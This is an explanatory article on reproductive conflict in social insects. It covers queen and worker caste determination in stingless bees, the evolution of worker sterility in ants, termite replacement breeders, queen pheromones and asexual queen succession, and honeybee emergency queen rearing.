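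Destroying workers' eggs can remove the benefit of laying them, but killing queens does not remove the benefit to a *Melipona* larva of becoming one. All the queens come from the same kind of cell, so one of them will inherit the swarm however many die. If workers kill 19 out of every 20 at random, each queen still has the same chance as her sisters. In the models of Wenseleers and colleagues, a larva's prospects depend on her survival relative to other queens, so a death rate that applies to all of them cancels out.

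Killing a queen also saves the colony little, because she has already eaten as much as a worker would have and the colony has lost the work that worker would have done. Honeybee nurses control a larva's food while it can still change what she becomes, so the colony gets a worker from the same egg. This is why honeybees, whose female larvae are related by only 0.3, waste far fewer of them than *Melipona*, whose larvae are related by 0.75.

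### Genes, food or choice

Not all biologists accept that *Melipona* larvae decide for themselves. In 1948 the Brazilian geneticist Warwick Kerr proposed that a female can become a queen only if she has two different versions of each of two genes. A queen would then be *AaBb*. If she mates with a male carrying *A* and *B*, only the quarter of her daughters that inherit *a* and *b* from her can become queens. The proportion is the same whichever versions the male carries. Real colonies usually produce fewer queens than this, which supporters of the hypothesis explain by arguing that poorly fed larvae with the right genes become workers.

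Jarau and colleagues identified geraniol as the main compound in the labial glands of *M. beecheii* nurses and injected it into the food of newly sealed cells. Of 158 females from treated cells, 39 became queens (25 per cent), compared with 20 of 212 from untreated cells (9 per cent). They concluded that nurses trigger queen development by adding labial gland secretion to some cells, but only in larvae with the right genes, in line with Kerr's idea.

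A sample of 158 is consistent with any proportion from about 18 to 32 per cent, so the match with Kerr's 25 per cent is less exact than it looks. All the larvae came from one colony, and the researchers did not puncture or inject the control cells. The geraniol treatment had no effect in a later test on the same species.

If workers do control caste, it is also unclear why they would produce so many queens only to kill them. Surplus queens might spread the workers' genes by leaving to take over unrelated colonies, as they do in a related species, but genetic markers showed no sign of this in *M. beecheii*.

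Kerr's mechanism could be consistent with the evolutionary argument, since selection might have favoured a genetic system that produces roughly the proportion of queens that suits the larvae. One gene would give 50 per cent queens, two genes 25 per cent and three genes 12.5 per cent. Two genes came closest to the old prediction of 20 per cent, but three would be closer to the revised 10 per cent. Kerr assumed three genes for some species, but that idea was later dropped. The mechanism remains unsettled, and *Stingless bee classification and biology* still attributes caste in *Melipona* to what workers feed the larvae.

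### Dwarf queens

Most other stingless bees rear queens in larger cells at the edge of the comb. Workers typically make these by combining two ordinary cells. The amount of food a larva eats seems to strongly affect whether it becomes a queen. In *Queens become workers*, dos Santos, Acosta and colleagues (2016) gave laboratory-reared *Plebeia droryana* larvae enough food to become queens, but added a pesticide to it. Many died, and most of the survivors became workers, probably because they ate less.

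Some larvae get around this control. In a few species, a larva may break into a neighbouring cell and eat the food there. In others, some females in worker cells develop into dwarf queens, which are the size of workers but can head a colony. In *Schwarziana quadripunctata*, about 0.6 per cent of females in worker cells become dwarf queens. Dwarfs make up 86 per cent of the queens reared but only 22 per cent of those heading colonies, so a dwarf has about 4.6 per cent of a normal queen's chance of heading a colony. Workers kill most of the dwarfs and keep the larger queens in special cells.

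Here killing can discourage larvae, because dwarfs compete with normal queens that workers spare. Wenseleers and colleagues calculated that becoming a dwarf queen pays if

(*S*/*q*) × (1 − *R*<sub>f</sub>) > (*R*<sub>f</sub> + *R*<sub>m</sub>)/*n*

where *S* is a dwarf's survival relative to a normal queen's, *q* is the number of queen cells and *n* is the number of worker cells. With a once-mated queen that produces the males, this simplifies to *S* > 4*q*/*n*. In *Schwarziana* only about one female in 800 grows up in a queen cell, so dwarfs would have to survive less than 0.5 per cent as well as normal queens before no larva gained by trying. At 4.6 per cent, the full model predicts that nearly a fifth of the females in worker cells should become dwarf queens, about 30 times the real figure.

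Something besides killing must be holding them back, most likely low fertility, which the model leaves out. A larva does better as a worker if, as a queen, she would lay less than 75 per cent as many eggs as a full sister would. *Schwarziana* dwarf queens do lay fewer eggs than normal ones.

Dwarf queens may also explain why *Melipona* rears all its queens in ordinary cells. The family tree of stingless bees suggests that its ancestors built queen cells and later stopped. Ferreira and colleagues propose that dwarf queens became so numerous that building special cells for larger ones was no longer worth the workers' effort.

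## Ants whose workers can never reproduce

A honeybee larva raised as a worker can no longer become a queen, but she still grows ovaries and may lay eggs that develop into males. In many ant species, workers cannot reproduce at all. In *Larger colony sizes favour greater division of labour between queens and workers*, Turner, Bell-Roberts and colleagues (2026) classified 546 ant species by their workers' maximum physical capacity to reproduce. In 42 per cent of the species, workers could not have any offspring.

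### Degrees of sterility

Biologists work out what offspring a worker could produce mainly by dissecting her. They look for a spermatheca, the pouch where a female stores sperm, and count her ovarioles. A worker with both may be able to mate and have daughters. A worker with ovarioles but no working spermatheca can lay only unfertilised eggs, which develop into males in nearly all species. A worker without ovarioles cannot lay eggs at all.

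Counting ovarioles does not show whether a worker's eggs can develop. In many ant species, workers lay eggs that their nestmates eat, and in some species they may lay no other kind. *Camponotus floridanus*, the carpenter ant that starts policing as its colony grows, shows how such eggs could arise. According to *Modeling evolutionary transitions in social insects*, the protein Vasa, which an embryo needs to form its own eggs or sperm, sits at the rear end of a queen's egg cells. In many workers' egg cells it is in the wrong place, and the embryos often fail. These workers can still lay fat-filled eggs that feed the colony, so selection could preserve their ovaries even after these organs became nearly useless for reproduction.

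| What workers can produce | What biologists find | Share of the 546 species |
|---|---|---|
| Sons and daughters, by mating | Ovarioles and a working spermatheca | 10% |
| Daughters without mating (thelytoky) | Ovarioles, and unfertilised eggs that become females | 1% |
| Sons only | Ovarioles but no working spermatheca | 47% |
| No offspring | No ovarioles, or ovarioles whose eggs never develop | 42% |

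The percentages are approximate because Turner and colleagues classified some species from others in the same genus.

Most workers that could reproduce do not. In 95 per cent of 522 species, workers had no offspring in normal colonies with a queen. In the other count, workers had sons in 69 of 90 species, but that count included bees and wasps and left out species whose workers have no functional ovaries. It may also rely more on genetic tests, which can detect small numbers of workers' sons that observers miss.

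### Which workers have no ovaries

Peeters and Ito (2015), in *Wingless and dwarf workers underlie the ecological success of ants*, compared ovariole numbers in 106 genera, largely from their own unpublished dissections. In most poneroids, the group that includes *Harpegnathos* and *Diacamma*, workers have as many ovarioles as queens, usually six or eight. In most formicoids, the branch that includes carpenter ants and fire ants, workers have only two. Nearly all formicoid workers also lack a spermatheca.

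Peeters and Ito found "dwarf" workers with no ovaries, and heads no more than a millimetre wide, in six genera of the first group and at least eight of the second, including the fire ants (*Solenopsis*), *Pheidole* and *Monomorium*. Peeters and Ito knew of no wasp or bee whose workers lack reproductive organs, although Hammond and Keller describe workers of some stingless bees as completely sterile.

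An experiment on the pharaoh ant, *Monomorium pharaonis*, suggests that workers lose their ovaries early in development. Extra juvenile hormone made larvae that would have become workers develop more like queens. After pupation they had wing buds, the small extra eyes of a flying insect, flight muscles and queen-like brains, but their ovaries did not respond. The fate of the cells that would have produced eggs must therefore have been settled well before the treatment, while much of the rest of the body could still change.

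### Three proposed routes to sterility

Effective policing could make worker ovaries useless. If other workers eat nearly every egg a worker lays, she loses almost nothing by having smaller ovaries, and the colony saves the food needed to build them. But policing removes the benefit of laying eggs only as long as the colony has a queen, and honeybee workers have kept working ovaries despite it. In more than half of ant species, workers keep some ability to reproduce but rarely use it while a queen is present. This suggests that their ovaries are useful in some other way, either for laying food eggs or for producing sons that are reared after the queen dies.

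Large colony size is a second route to worker sterility. *Colony Size Evolution and the Origin of Eusociality in Corbiculate Bees* explains that a worker's chance of replacing the queen shrinks as more workers compete for the position. If all workers had an equal chance, it would be one in 20 in a colony of 20 and one in 10,000 in a colony of 10,000. Keeping the organs needed to mate and breed is therefore reasonable for workers in the smaller colony but wasteful in the larger one.

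Turner and colleagues tested this idea on the ant family tree. Species whose workers had less reproductive ability did have larger colonies. A further analysis of 124 species showed that workers more often lost the ability to mate in lineages with large colonies, and more often regained it in those with small ones. The same method showed no link between colony size and complete sterility.

That makes sense, because a worker must mate to replace a queen fully but can lay male eggs without mating. Peeters and Ito's examples also count against colony size as the cause of ovary loss. *Hypoponera* workers have no ovaries, yet their colonies have at most a few hundred workers. Some *Pheidole* species that live in tropical twigs have fewer than 50 workers per colony.

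The third route is through the larva's diet. Queens and workers can differ greatly in size. A queen of the driver ant *Dorylus nigricans*, for example, has about 350 times the volume of the smallest workers. Matte and LeBoeuf (2025), in *Innovation in ant larval feeding*, suggest that such specialisation became possible as adults gained more control over how larvae develop. When caste is determined early, queens and workers have longer to develop differently, and a small body without ovaries takes few resources to build.

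Workers can evolve small size without losing their ovaries, though. Dwarf workers evolved in two other large subfamilies, which include carpenter ants and the Argentine ant, and Peeters and Ito found no case there of dwarf workers without ovaries. In the comparison by Turner and colleagues, the size difference between queens and workers did not predict workers' reproductive ability, but that test included only 32 species.

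### The point of no return

Wilson suggested in the early 1970s that a social species can become so specialised that its descendants cannot go back to living alone. He and Hölldobler later placed this "point of no return" at the evolution of anatomically distinct workers, and described reversal after it as "impossible, or at least difficult and uncommon".

Boomsma and Gawne (2018), in *Superorganismality and caste differentiation as points of no return*, place the point of no return at the evolution of a caste that never mates. They call colonies beyond that point superorganisms, by analogy with a body in which only a few cells are specialised for reproduction. Ants, honeybees, hornets and the termites with the most specialised castes all qualify, so workers need not be completely sterile.

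Boomsma connects this point to lifelong monogamy. If the mother mates once, a daughter is on average as closely related to her siblings as to her own offspring. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* points out that, by Hamilton's rule, the slightest advantage in rearing siblings is then enough to favour helping. With two fathers, her average relatedness to siblings falls to 0.375, and for helping to be favoured she must rear a third more siblings than she could have had offspring. With ten fathers, she must rear about 80 per cent more.

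The monogamy has to last because a permanent worker cannot change her mind. A helper that can still breed may leave if her mother dies and a sister takes over the nest. A worker that became one as a larva is then left to rear nieces and nephews, related to her by 0.375. In *Lifetime monogamy and the evolution of eusociality* (Boomsma 2009), the claim is that permanently sterile castes arose only where parents stayed together for life. (In ants, bees and wasps the male dies, and the queen uses his stored sperm.)

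The main evidence comes from *Ancestral Monogamy Shows Kin Selection Is Key to the Evolution of Eusociality* (2008), which compared 267 species of bees, wasps and ants. In all eight lineages that had independently evolved colonies with workers, the ancestral queens mated with one male. But *The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics* argues that nearly all the ancestors of these insects seem to have mated once, whether or not their descendants became social. All eight lineages were also haplodiploid, but that alone would not show that haplodiploidy caused workers to evolve.

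Models give mixed support to the idea that single mating by queens favours worker sterility. *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies* tested four scenarios and found that single mating always made worker sterility easier to evolve, leaving aside sterility that also harms the workers' relatives. *Hamilton's rule is essential but insufficient for understanding monogamy's role* reports that single mating helps if workers give up reproduction themselves, but that the number of mates makes no difference if the mother forces sterility on them. If workers can already have only sons, and the queen gains little by stopping them, multiple mating can favour sterility more than single mating does. Many ants were probably in roughly that position before their workers became completely sterile, so monogamy may explain why workers stopped mating but not why some then lost their ovaries.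 Turner and colleagues found no link between queens' mating frequency and workers' reproductive ability in 60 species.

*Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the onset of eusociality* adds that helpers could evolve even with two or three fathers if colonies grew fast enough. With the growth rate measured in the paper wasp *Polistes gallicus*, however, they could evolve only with a single father. Boomsma (2025), in *Maternal manipulation in the social Hymenoptera*, rejects a different model, in which mothers underfeed their daughters, partly because he thinks permanent castes did not evolve from temporary helpers. If he is right, models of how helping starts explain less about how permanent castes evolved.

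### Which lineages have gone back

Several groups of bees have returned to solitary life. In the halictine bees, whose females can all breed, social life evolved three times and disappeared as many as twelve times. Rehan, Leys and Schwarz (2012), in *A Mid-Cretaceous Origin of Sociality in Xylocopine Bees*, found at least four returns in the xylocopine subfamily, whose social ancestor had very small colonies and no physically distinct workers. No returns are known in ants, termites, social wasps, or honeybees and their social relatives. So far this is the pattern the thesis predicts.

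The allodapine bees do not fit it. Their colonies rarely have more than ten females, and in virtually every species each female can nest and breed alone. Chenoweth, Tierney and colleagues (2007), in *Social complexity in bees is not sufficient to explain lack of reversions*, studied the one species thought to have become solitary, *Halterapis nigrinervis*. More than half of the 52 nests they collected held several females, and these nests were far more likely to contain brood. The allodapines therefore seem to have stayed social for over 40 million years without a worker caste to hold them there. (If so, the four returns that Rehan and colleagues found must lie in other branches of the subfamily, which includes the allodapines.)

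Chenoweth and colleagues attribute this to how the bees rear their young. Allodapine larvae grow up in an open tunnel, so a lone mother leaves them unguarded whenever she forages. Halictine bees seal each egg in a cell with all its food, which gives it some protection. Ants, termites and social wasps also rear young that need adults to protect them, so a solitary descendant might be possible but do badly. In many ants a young queen forages and raises her first brood alone, and in the queenless ants every female may be able to breed, yet none of these species has become solitary.

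There are too few independent origins for this comparison to show that open nests are the cause. It does show that a lineage can stay social for a very long time and still be able to give up social living.

Some ants have lost the worker caste. One example listed by Bugs With Mike, an insect website, is *Pheidole elecebra*, which lives in the nests of *Pheidole ceres* and relies on that species' workers. *Pheidole* workers have no ovaries, but this did not prevent the loss of the caste, because a species without workers needs only queens and males, which are fertile. Boomsma and Gawne classify such parasites as reductions, not returns, because they cannot live freely.

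They also include irreversibility in their definition of a major transition, while calling it a testable assumption. This makes the thesis hard to refute, because someone could always say that a lineage that reverted had never completed the transition.

Worker fertility seems less fixed than social living, which no ant has abandoned. Turner and colleagues estimate that complete worker sterility evolved about 17 times in ants and was lost about 20 times, and that workers lost the ability to mate 16 times and regained it 5 times. If those five cases are real, the loss of mating is not always permanent. The counts are uncertain because the ant family tree is well known only down to genus, and a misplaced species can make one change look like two. Regaining worker fertility is still plausible because queens carry the genes for building ovaries, and workers that lay only food eggs already have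 ovaries.

### What total sterility buys and costs

If no worker can lay eggs, the colony has no conflict over who produces the males. It loses no labour to laying workers, and workers need not inspect eggs or risk destroying the queen's by mistake, as honeybees do. But policing and restraint already achieve most of this in species with fertile workers. The extra gain from losing the ovaries may be small, and most of it may come from workers needing fewer resources.

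When a colony loses its only queen, honeybee workers and the workers of many ants can rear a last brood of males, but workers without ovaries cannot. Suppose one colony in ten outlives its queen, and its workers could then rear males worth a fifth of a year's normal output. Keeping ovaries would add 2 per cent of a year's output on average, so selection would favour losing them only if having them reduced output by more than that.

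Several laying queens would reduce this cost, since the death of one would not end egg-laying. Turner and colleagues found that workers had less reproductive ability in species with more queens, but their causal analyses did not show that extra queens led to complete sterility. Unmated winged queens in the nest might also help. In *Male fire ant neurotransmitter precursors trigger reproductive development in females after mating*, such females injected with tyramine, a compound that normally rises after mating, had roughly twice the ovariole development of those injected with saline. Their ovaries can therefore develop without sperm, and any unfertilised eggs they laid would become males.

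### The conflicts that remain

Sterile workers still have a stake in which queens breed. Fire ant workers, for example, kill some of the laying queens in multi-queen colonies. Queens in the same nest also compete over whose eggs the workers rear.

Workers and queens can disagree about the sex ratio as well. If the queen mated once and lays all the male eggs, selection on her workers favours putting three times as much food into new queens as into males, in line with their relatedness to sisters and brothers, while the queen does best with equal amounts. If workers laid all the males, the halving of relatedness to males would no longer apply. A worker that did not lay would then be as closely related to her nephews as to her sisters, and the queen as closely related to her grandsons as to her daughters, so both would favour equal amounts. Total sterility, like completely effective policing,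 therefore settles the dispute over male eggs in a way that leaves the one over the sex ratio at its largest. (With two fathers, the workers' preferred ratio drops to 2 to 1, and with ten it is 1.2 to 1.)

Workers seem to act on this difference without laying eggs themselves. Hammond and Keller cite three ants, *Leptothorax acervorum*, *Formica exsecta* and *Myrmica tahoensis*, in which the sex ratio varied between colonies as relatedness predicts, but the share of males that were workers' sons did not. Workers in all three species have ovaries, but workers without ovaries also rear larvae, so they too could favour females.

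## Kings, queens and replacement breeders in termites

A young termite king and queen found a colony together and continue to mate. Their workers include both males and females. Unlike many ant workers, termite workers have no reason to favour sisters over brothers, because they are related by 0.5 to both.

Termites have no dispute over male eggs either. Males have a Y chromosome, so an unfertilised termite egg can only develop into a female, as *Evolution of the asexual queen succession system* explains, and a worker cannot have a son without a mate. To breed in the nest where it hatched, a termite must first moult into a form called a replacement reproductive, or neotenic. Most of the conflict is therefore over which termites make this moult and which survive it.

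If a termite queen dies and one of her daughters breeds with the king, half of the offspring's genes come from the daughter and half from her father, to whom she is related by 0.5. Her relatedness to her offspring is therefore 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75. The other workers are related by 0.5 to both new parents, so their relatedness to the brood stays at 0.5, as it was when their mother laid the eggs. The same values apply if a brother and sister replace both parents. Each worker would gain relatedness by becoming the replacement, but loses none if a sibling does so instead. An ant worker does lose relatedness when a sister replaces their mother, because she is related to the sister's offspring by only 0.375. These figures do not include any harm from inbreeding.

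### Worker, soldier, founder or replacement

Termites have no pupal stage. A young termite changes through a series of moults, which can lead to four kinds of adult life.

| Path | What the termite does | Can it breed? |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | Stays in the nest without wings | In many species, by moulting into a replacement reproductive |
| Soldier | Defends the nest | No, except in a few species whose mature colonies produce some soldiers with working reproductive organs |
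| Winged founder | Flies off, pairs and starts a colony | Yes, as a king or queen |
| Replacement reproductive | Stays in the nest and never flies | Yes, often with a relative |

*A new narrative for social immunity research in termites* describes two schemes for how termites reach these forms. In the linear scheme, which is probably ancestral, a young termite can moult towards the winged form, moult without advancing, or moult backwards. In the other, termites commit early and permanently to a line with wing buds (nymphs) or a line without them (workers). In *Reticulitermes speratus*, the most common termite in Japan, the lines split after two larval stages, according to *Effect of Norharmane in vitro on Juvenile Hormone Epoxide Hydrolase Activity*. Either line can still produce replacement reproductives. A high level of juvenile hormone leads to a soldier and a low level to a replacement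 reproductive.

How many helpers can still breed depends partly on how the species feeds. Wood-dwelling termites spend their lives in one piece of wood that is both nest and food, and their colonies reach only 600 to 8,000 individuals. Most of their helpers are immatures that could still become founders or replacements. The termite biologist Judith Korb describes these helpers as following a "sit and wait" strategy, in which they wait for a chance to breed and do little brood care. Foraging termites leave the nest for food and have true workers, which cannot return to the winged line. In *R. speratus*, these workers care for brood by carrying eggs to nursery chambers, grooming them and coating them with saliva.

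Biologists have reported replacement breeders in 61.7 per cent of the genera of "lower" termites, which digest wood with the help of protozoa in their guts. The figure is 13.4 per cent for the "higher" termites, a single family without these protozoa. Some of the gap may arise because breeders are hard to find in large or hidden nests.

### The scent that holds back new queens

Biologists suspected in the 1930s that termite breeders release something that keeps their nestmates from breeding. Karlson and Lüscher, who first defined the word "pheromone", had this effect in mind, according to *Social interactions affecting caste development through physiological actions in termites*. The chemistry was not known in any termite until Matsuura, Himuro and colleagues (2010) worked it out for *R. speratus* in *Identification of a pheromone regulating caste differentiation in termites*.

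Matsuura's *Multifunctional Queen Pheromone and Maintenance of Reproductive Harmony in Termite Colonies* describes experiments in which researchers kept groups of termites with or without a laying queen. The queen's presence greatly reduced the number of new queens, whether they developed from nymphs or workers, but did not significantly change the number of new kings. She had the same effect from inside a double-mesh cage, so the signal had to travel through the air.

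They then collected the vapours given off by 100 queens and found two compounds that workers and nymphs lacked, n-butyl-n-butyrate and 2-methyl-1-butanol, in a ratio of about 2 to 1. To imitate a queen, they let a synthetic blend of the two evaporate slowly from an unglazed ceramic ball into the termites' dish. The blend strongly suppressed the development of new queens but had no effect on new kings, and neither compound suppressed new queens on its own.

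Eggs give off the same two compounds. Queenless groups that received 100 eggs a day produced fewer new queens than groups without eggs, but 20 eggs a day made no significant difference. Eggs killed by freezing emitted neither compound, so live eggs must make the compounds themselves.

Matsuura regards the blend as an honest signal of fertility. Queens isolated in dishes with a few workers laid fewer eggs, probably because they were poorly fed, and once they stopped laying, the blend was undetectable. The scent therefore follows egg-laying closely, but this does not show what would happen to a female that produced it without laying. The eggs' contribution to the scent would at least be hard to fake, because a cheat would need many eggs.

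The blend also affects other queens. Groups of 200 workers produced about as many eggs with three queens as with one, so each of the three laid less. A shortage of food or care could explain the drop, but queens exposed to the synthetic blend also laid fewer eggs. It is unclear whether the blend acts on the queens' own hormones or leads workers to feed them less.

According to NC State (2010), where one of the termite blend's discoverers worked, the honeybee queen's pheromone acts on the workers that rear queens, while the termite blend acts directly on the termites that might become queens.

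### Royal scents in other termites

A volatile signal suits a large colony, where few termites ever touch a queen. In small wood-dwelling colonies, breeders seem to inhibit their nestmates by contact. Among higher termites, whose colonies can contain millions, biologists have identified one inhibitory signal, the alcohol nerolidol in *Embiratermes neotenicus*. *Identification of a queen primer pheromone in higher termites* explains that earlier candidates had been hard to test because these termites do badly in captivity. In an experiment on ten colonies from French Guiana, nerolidol prevented nymphs from becoming new queens, according to Charles University's *Pheromones*.

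Work published since 2025 has begun to trace how termites make such compounds. *Expansion of the geranylgeranyl pyrophosphate synthase gene family* reports that, of the *E. neotenicus* castes compared, only replacement queens had substantial amounts of terpenes, the class that includes nerolidol. It links termites' production of terpenes to extra copies of genes in one family. Soldiers of another species, *Nasutitermes takasagoensis*, also produce terpenes, so termites use them for more than royal signals.

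Hydrocarbons matter too, at least for recognising breeders. In *Identification of a queen and king recognition pheromone in the subterranean termite* (2018), Funaro, Böröczky and colleagues found heneicosane, a straight chain of 21 carbon atoms, on replacement queens and kings of the eastern subterranean termite, *Reticulitermes flavipes*, but not on workers. Termites shake their bodies near breeders, so the researchers counted shakes. A live queen drew about 23 in a session and a king about 42, compared with 6 for a worker. Glass dummies coated with heneicosane also made termites shake, more so when the researchers added the scent of nestmate workers. A similar hydrocarbon, tetracosane, did not.

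The lowest dose of heneicosane was about three queens' worth, and without the workers' scent only the two higher doses, about 30 and 300 queens' worth, had a clear effect. The tests also measured shaking, not breeding. *Distinct chemical blends produced by different reproductive castes in the subterranean termite* reports that nobody knows whether heneicosane suppresses replacement breeders, and that founding kings and queens of the same species lack it.

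Funaro and colleagues infer that termites used hydrocarbons as royal signals about 150 million years ago, some 50 million years before ants, bees and wasps did. That is a broad inference from one species, particularly as in the drywood termite *Cryptotermes secundus* heneicosane seems to occur only in workers. Termite castes usually have the same hydrocarbons in different proportions, according to *Comparative Patterns of Cuticular Hydrocarbon Diversity in Termites Across Castes*.

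There is genetic evidence for a similar signal in *C. secundus*. In *Molecular basis for the reproductive division of labour in a lower termite*, Weil, Rehli and Korb (2007) identified five genes that were highly active in female replacement reproductives. One of them, *Neofem4*, helps to make hydrocarbons. When researchers later suppressed it, workers had trouble recognising their queen and became more aggressive.

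Nobody has yet found the receptors termites use to smell their queens. Termites and ants both use hydrocarbons to recognise nestmates and signal fertility. Ants have a greatly enlarged group of smell-receptor genes, but *Identification of the trail-following pheromone receptor in termites* reports no comparable enlargement in termites.

### Fighting over an empty place

In two wood-dwelling species, *Zootermopsis angusticollis* and *Kalotermes flavicollis*, 48 hours without the breeders is enough to trigger replacement. In *Extended longevity of termite kings and queens is accompanied by extranuclear localization*, researchers separated groups of 50 *Prorhinotermes simplex* workers and 10 soldiers from their colonies. After about ten days, several workers of both sexes in each group began to turn into breeders.

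The first replacements influence which workers become reproductive next. Sun, Haynes and colleagues (2017) found in *Sex-specific inhibition and stimulation of worker-reproductive transition in a termite* that *R. flavipes* replacements inhibited this change in workers of their own sex and stimulated it in workers of the opposite sex. A lone new queen would thus tend to gain a mate and avoid rivals.

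Some groups still produce more breeders than survive. *Cooperative policing behaviour regulates reproductive division of labour in a termite* (Sun, Hampton and colleagues, 2020) describes how, in the same species, an older replacement bites a younger one and gives an alarm, and workers then gather and eat the injured termite. Similarly, in the queenless ant *Dinoponera*, the breeder marks a challenger and low-ranking workers hold her down. But termite workers kill a nestmate that has already moulted into a breeder, so the colony recovers only the nutrients in her body. Because older replacements attack younger ones, a worker that is going to become a replacement benefits from doing so early.

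Workers may also compete before anyone moults. When *Zootermopsis nevadensis* and *C. secundus* colonies have no breeders, workers head-butt each other more often, and *Reproductives and eggs trigger worker vibration in a subterranean termite* reports that the most aggressive workers become breeders. Korb gave Charles Darwin University (2025) a similar account of butting and biting over who inherits the colony. But in another lower termite, Bai, Shi and colleagues (2022) found in *Elusive workers are more likely to differentiate into replacement reproductives* that workers that avoided encounters were more likely to become breeders than aggressive ones. Avoiding encounters would make sense wherever nestmates attack developing rivals.

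Relatedness matters more when a colony has several breeding pairs, either because they founded it together or because neighbouring colonies merged. Korb told the university that termites in such colonies favour their closest kin when food is short, but feed everyone when it is plentiful.

A colony without breeders may even accept a king and queen of another species. In *Caste-Dependent Interspecific Tolerance Permits Alien Reproductives to Reproduce Within Host Colonies*, laboratory groups of *Reticulitermes* killed foreign workers but sometimes let a foreign king and queen live and breed. The workers gain nothing genetically from rearing another species' young, so they may be responding to a royal scent that the two species share. It is unclear whether this happens in the wild.

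### Queens that replace themselves

Until about 2009, biologists generally believed that replacement reproductives inbred, sometimes for many generations. In *R. speratus*, researchers searched more than 1,000 nests and recovered breeders from 54 colonies. Only two still had the founding queen. The others had an average of 57.6 replacement queens, usually with the original king, and only three colonies had replacement kings. Genetic markers showed that the founding queen had produced the replacement queens without a father, while the workers and winged termites came from sexual reproduction. This replacement of a queen by her asexually produced daughters is called asexual queen succession.

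A daughter from an unfertilised egg carries only her mother's genes, so when she mates with the king, half of her offspring's genes still come from the founding queen. A daughter from a fertilised egg gets half of her genes from the king. If she became queen and mated with him, only a quarter of her offspring's genes would come from the founding queen. That share would halve again each time another daughter from a fertilised egg took over as queen.

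| Breeders | Brood's genes from founding queen | Brood's genes from founding king | Chance that a young termite's two copies of a gene are the same ancestral copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding queen and king | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Ordinary daughter and founding king | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| That daughter's own daughter and founding king | 12.5% | 87.5% | 37.5% |
| Fatherless daughters and founding king | 50% | 50% | 0% |
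| Fatherless daughters and a son of the founding pair | 75% | 25% | 25% |

Measured values agree with the fourth row. The founding queens' relatedness was 0.49 to workers and 0.58 to winged termites, neither significantly different from 0.5, and the workers showed no sign of inbreeding. *The Longevity of Colonies of Fungus-Growing Termites* points out that the queen gains even more if a son replaces the king, as in the last row. Such replacement must be rare in *R. speratus*, whose kings usually outlive their queens.

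Each fatherless daughter in *R. speratus* has two identical copies of almost all her genes, because the egg restores its second set of chromosomes by copying its first. She can therefore pass on only one of her mother's two versions of each gene, but with 50 or more such queens in the nest, both versions almost certainly survive. Having identical copies also exposes harmful recessive genes, so a daughter with two bad copies is unlikely to become a functioning queen.

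The king would have a larger genetic share of the brood if he mated with an ordinary daughter, though the brood would be inbred. But he cannot fertilise every egg. Termite eggs normally have tiny openings that let sperm in, about nine on average in *Reticulitermes*, and queens produce fatherless daughters by laying eggs without them. Females of most diploid insects cannot choose whether to fertilise an egg, because a passing egg triggers the release of sperm.

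Asexual succession also leaves *R. speratus* workers with very little chance of becoming queens. Of 3,110 replacement queens from the field, 99.97 per cent had developed from nymphs, although workers can become queens in laboratory groups.

Vargo, Labadie and Matsuura (2011), in *Asexual queen succession in the subterranean termite Reticulitermes virginicus*, found the same system in a North American relative. Hellemans, Dolejšová and colleagues (2019), in *Widespread occurrence of asexual reproduction in higher termites of the Termes group*, counted six species with this system, in three lineages. These lineages restore the second set of chromosomes in different ways, which suggests that asexual reproduction evolved separately in each. The system is not always strict. In the higher termite *Cavitermes tuberosus*, about 82 per cent of replacement females came from unfertilised eggs, but so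 did 18 of 281 females that had wings or would develop them.

### A monopoly without haplodiploidy

Higher termite queens depend completely on their workers. Fromhage and colleagues argued that inclusive fitness, which counts an individual's own reproduction and its effects on its relatives' reproduction, cannot explain such an extreme division of labour. They reasoned that if a queen could not reproduce without help, all of her offspring would count towards the workers' inclusive fitness. Her own would be zero, and selection would never favour becoming a queen.

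*Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* replies that this misapplies the theory, which concerns the consequences of each individual's behaviour. If a queen can have *f* offspring with a worker's help and none without it, she gains *f* by breeding, and a worker related to her by *r* gains *r* × *f* by helping. Both do better than if either refused, and this does not require haplodiploidy. But the queen gains more than the worker whenever *r* is less than 1, so termites still have a reason to compete for her position.

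## What happens when the queen dies or declines

A termite colony that loses its queen can replace her with nymphs or workers already living in the nest. Adult honeybee workers cannot become queens, so a honeybee colony has to raise a new one from a young larva, and it has less than a week to start.

### Raising an emergency queen

When a honeybee queen dies, her pheromone stops passing through the colony and workers start building "emergency" queen cells around female larvae already growing in worker cells. They feed these larvae royal jelly. The larvae must be one to three days old, according to *Classifying the Biological Status of Honeybee Workers Using Gas Sensors*. Eggs take three days to hatch, so about six days after the queen's death, even the larvae from her last eggs are too old to become queens.

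Younger larvae are better candidates to replace the queen. In *The Honey Bee Colony's Criterion for Candidate Selection*, one-day-old larvae produced more sealed queen cells than three-day-old larvae, and more adult queens than two- or three-day-old ones. Four-day-old larvae produced no sealed queen cells. But a three-day-old larva is two days ahead of a one-day-old, and the first queen to emerge kills her rivals in their cells. A colony that builds cells around larvae of mixed ages could therefore end up with one of its poorer candidates.

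*Neonicotinoid pesticides severely affect honey bee queens* describes raising queens by moving one-day-old larvae into queen cells and watching for adults from 11 days later. The table combines this 11-day interval with the development times of eggs and workers.

| Days after the queen's death | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | The colony still has larvae young enough to become queens |
| About 9 to 15 | New queens emerge, the earliest from larvae that were already three days old when the queen died |
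| By about 12 | Workers have sealed the old queen's last worker larvae into their cells |
| About 21 | The last of the old queen's workers emerge |
| About 45 | The new queen's first workers emerge, if she starts laying around day 24 |

Even a successful replacement therefore leaves the colony without new workers for about three weeks.

Soon after emerging, the new queen flies out to mate, mostly with males from other colonies. According to *Methods to estimate breeding values in honey bees*, the males gather in places that draw bees from up to 10 kilometres away. She makes one or a few mating flights within a short period and never mates again, so she has to collect enough sperm to last her lifetime.

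A colony can fail at any step in replacing its queen. *Health status of honey bee colonies (Apis mellifera) and disease-related risk factors* found that Austrian colonies without a queen in July were more likely to die that summer. It lists several possible reasons: the new queen may disappear on her mating flight, fail to mate, or be weak or ill, or the workers may reject her. A queen who has not mated can lay only male eggs, so she cannot produce new workers.

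The condition of the nest also affects whether a colony can replace its queen. In *Re-using food resources from failed honey bee (Apis mellifera L.) colonies*, small colonies raised a mated, laying queen 83.9 per cent of the time, but those given contaminated comb and food did so only 32.6 per cent of the time.

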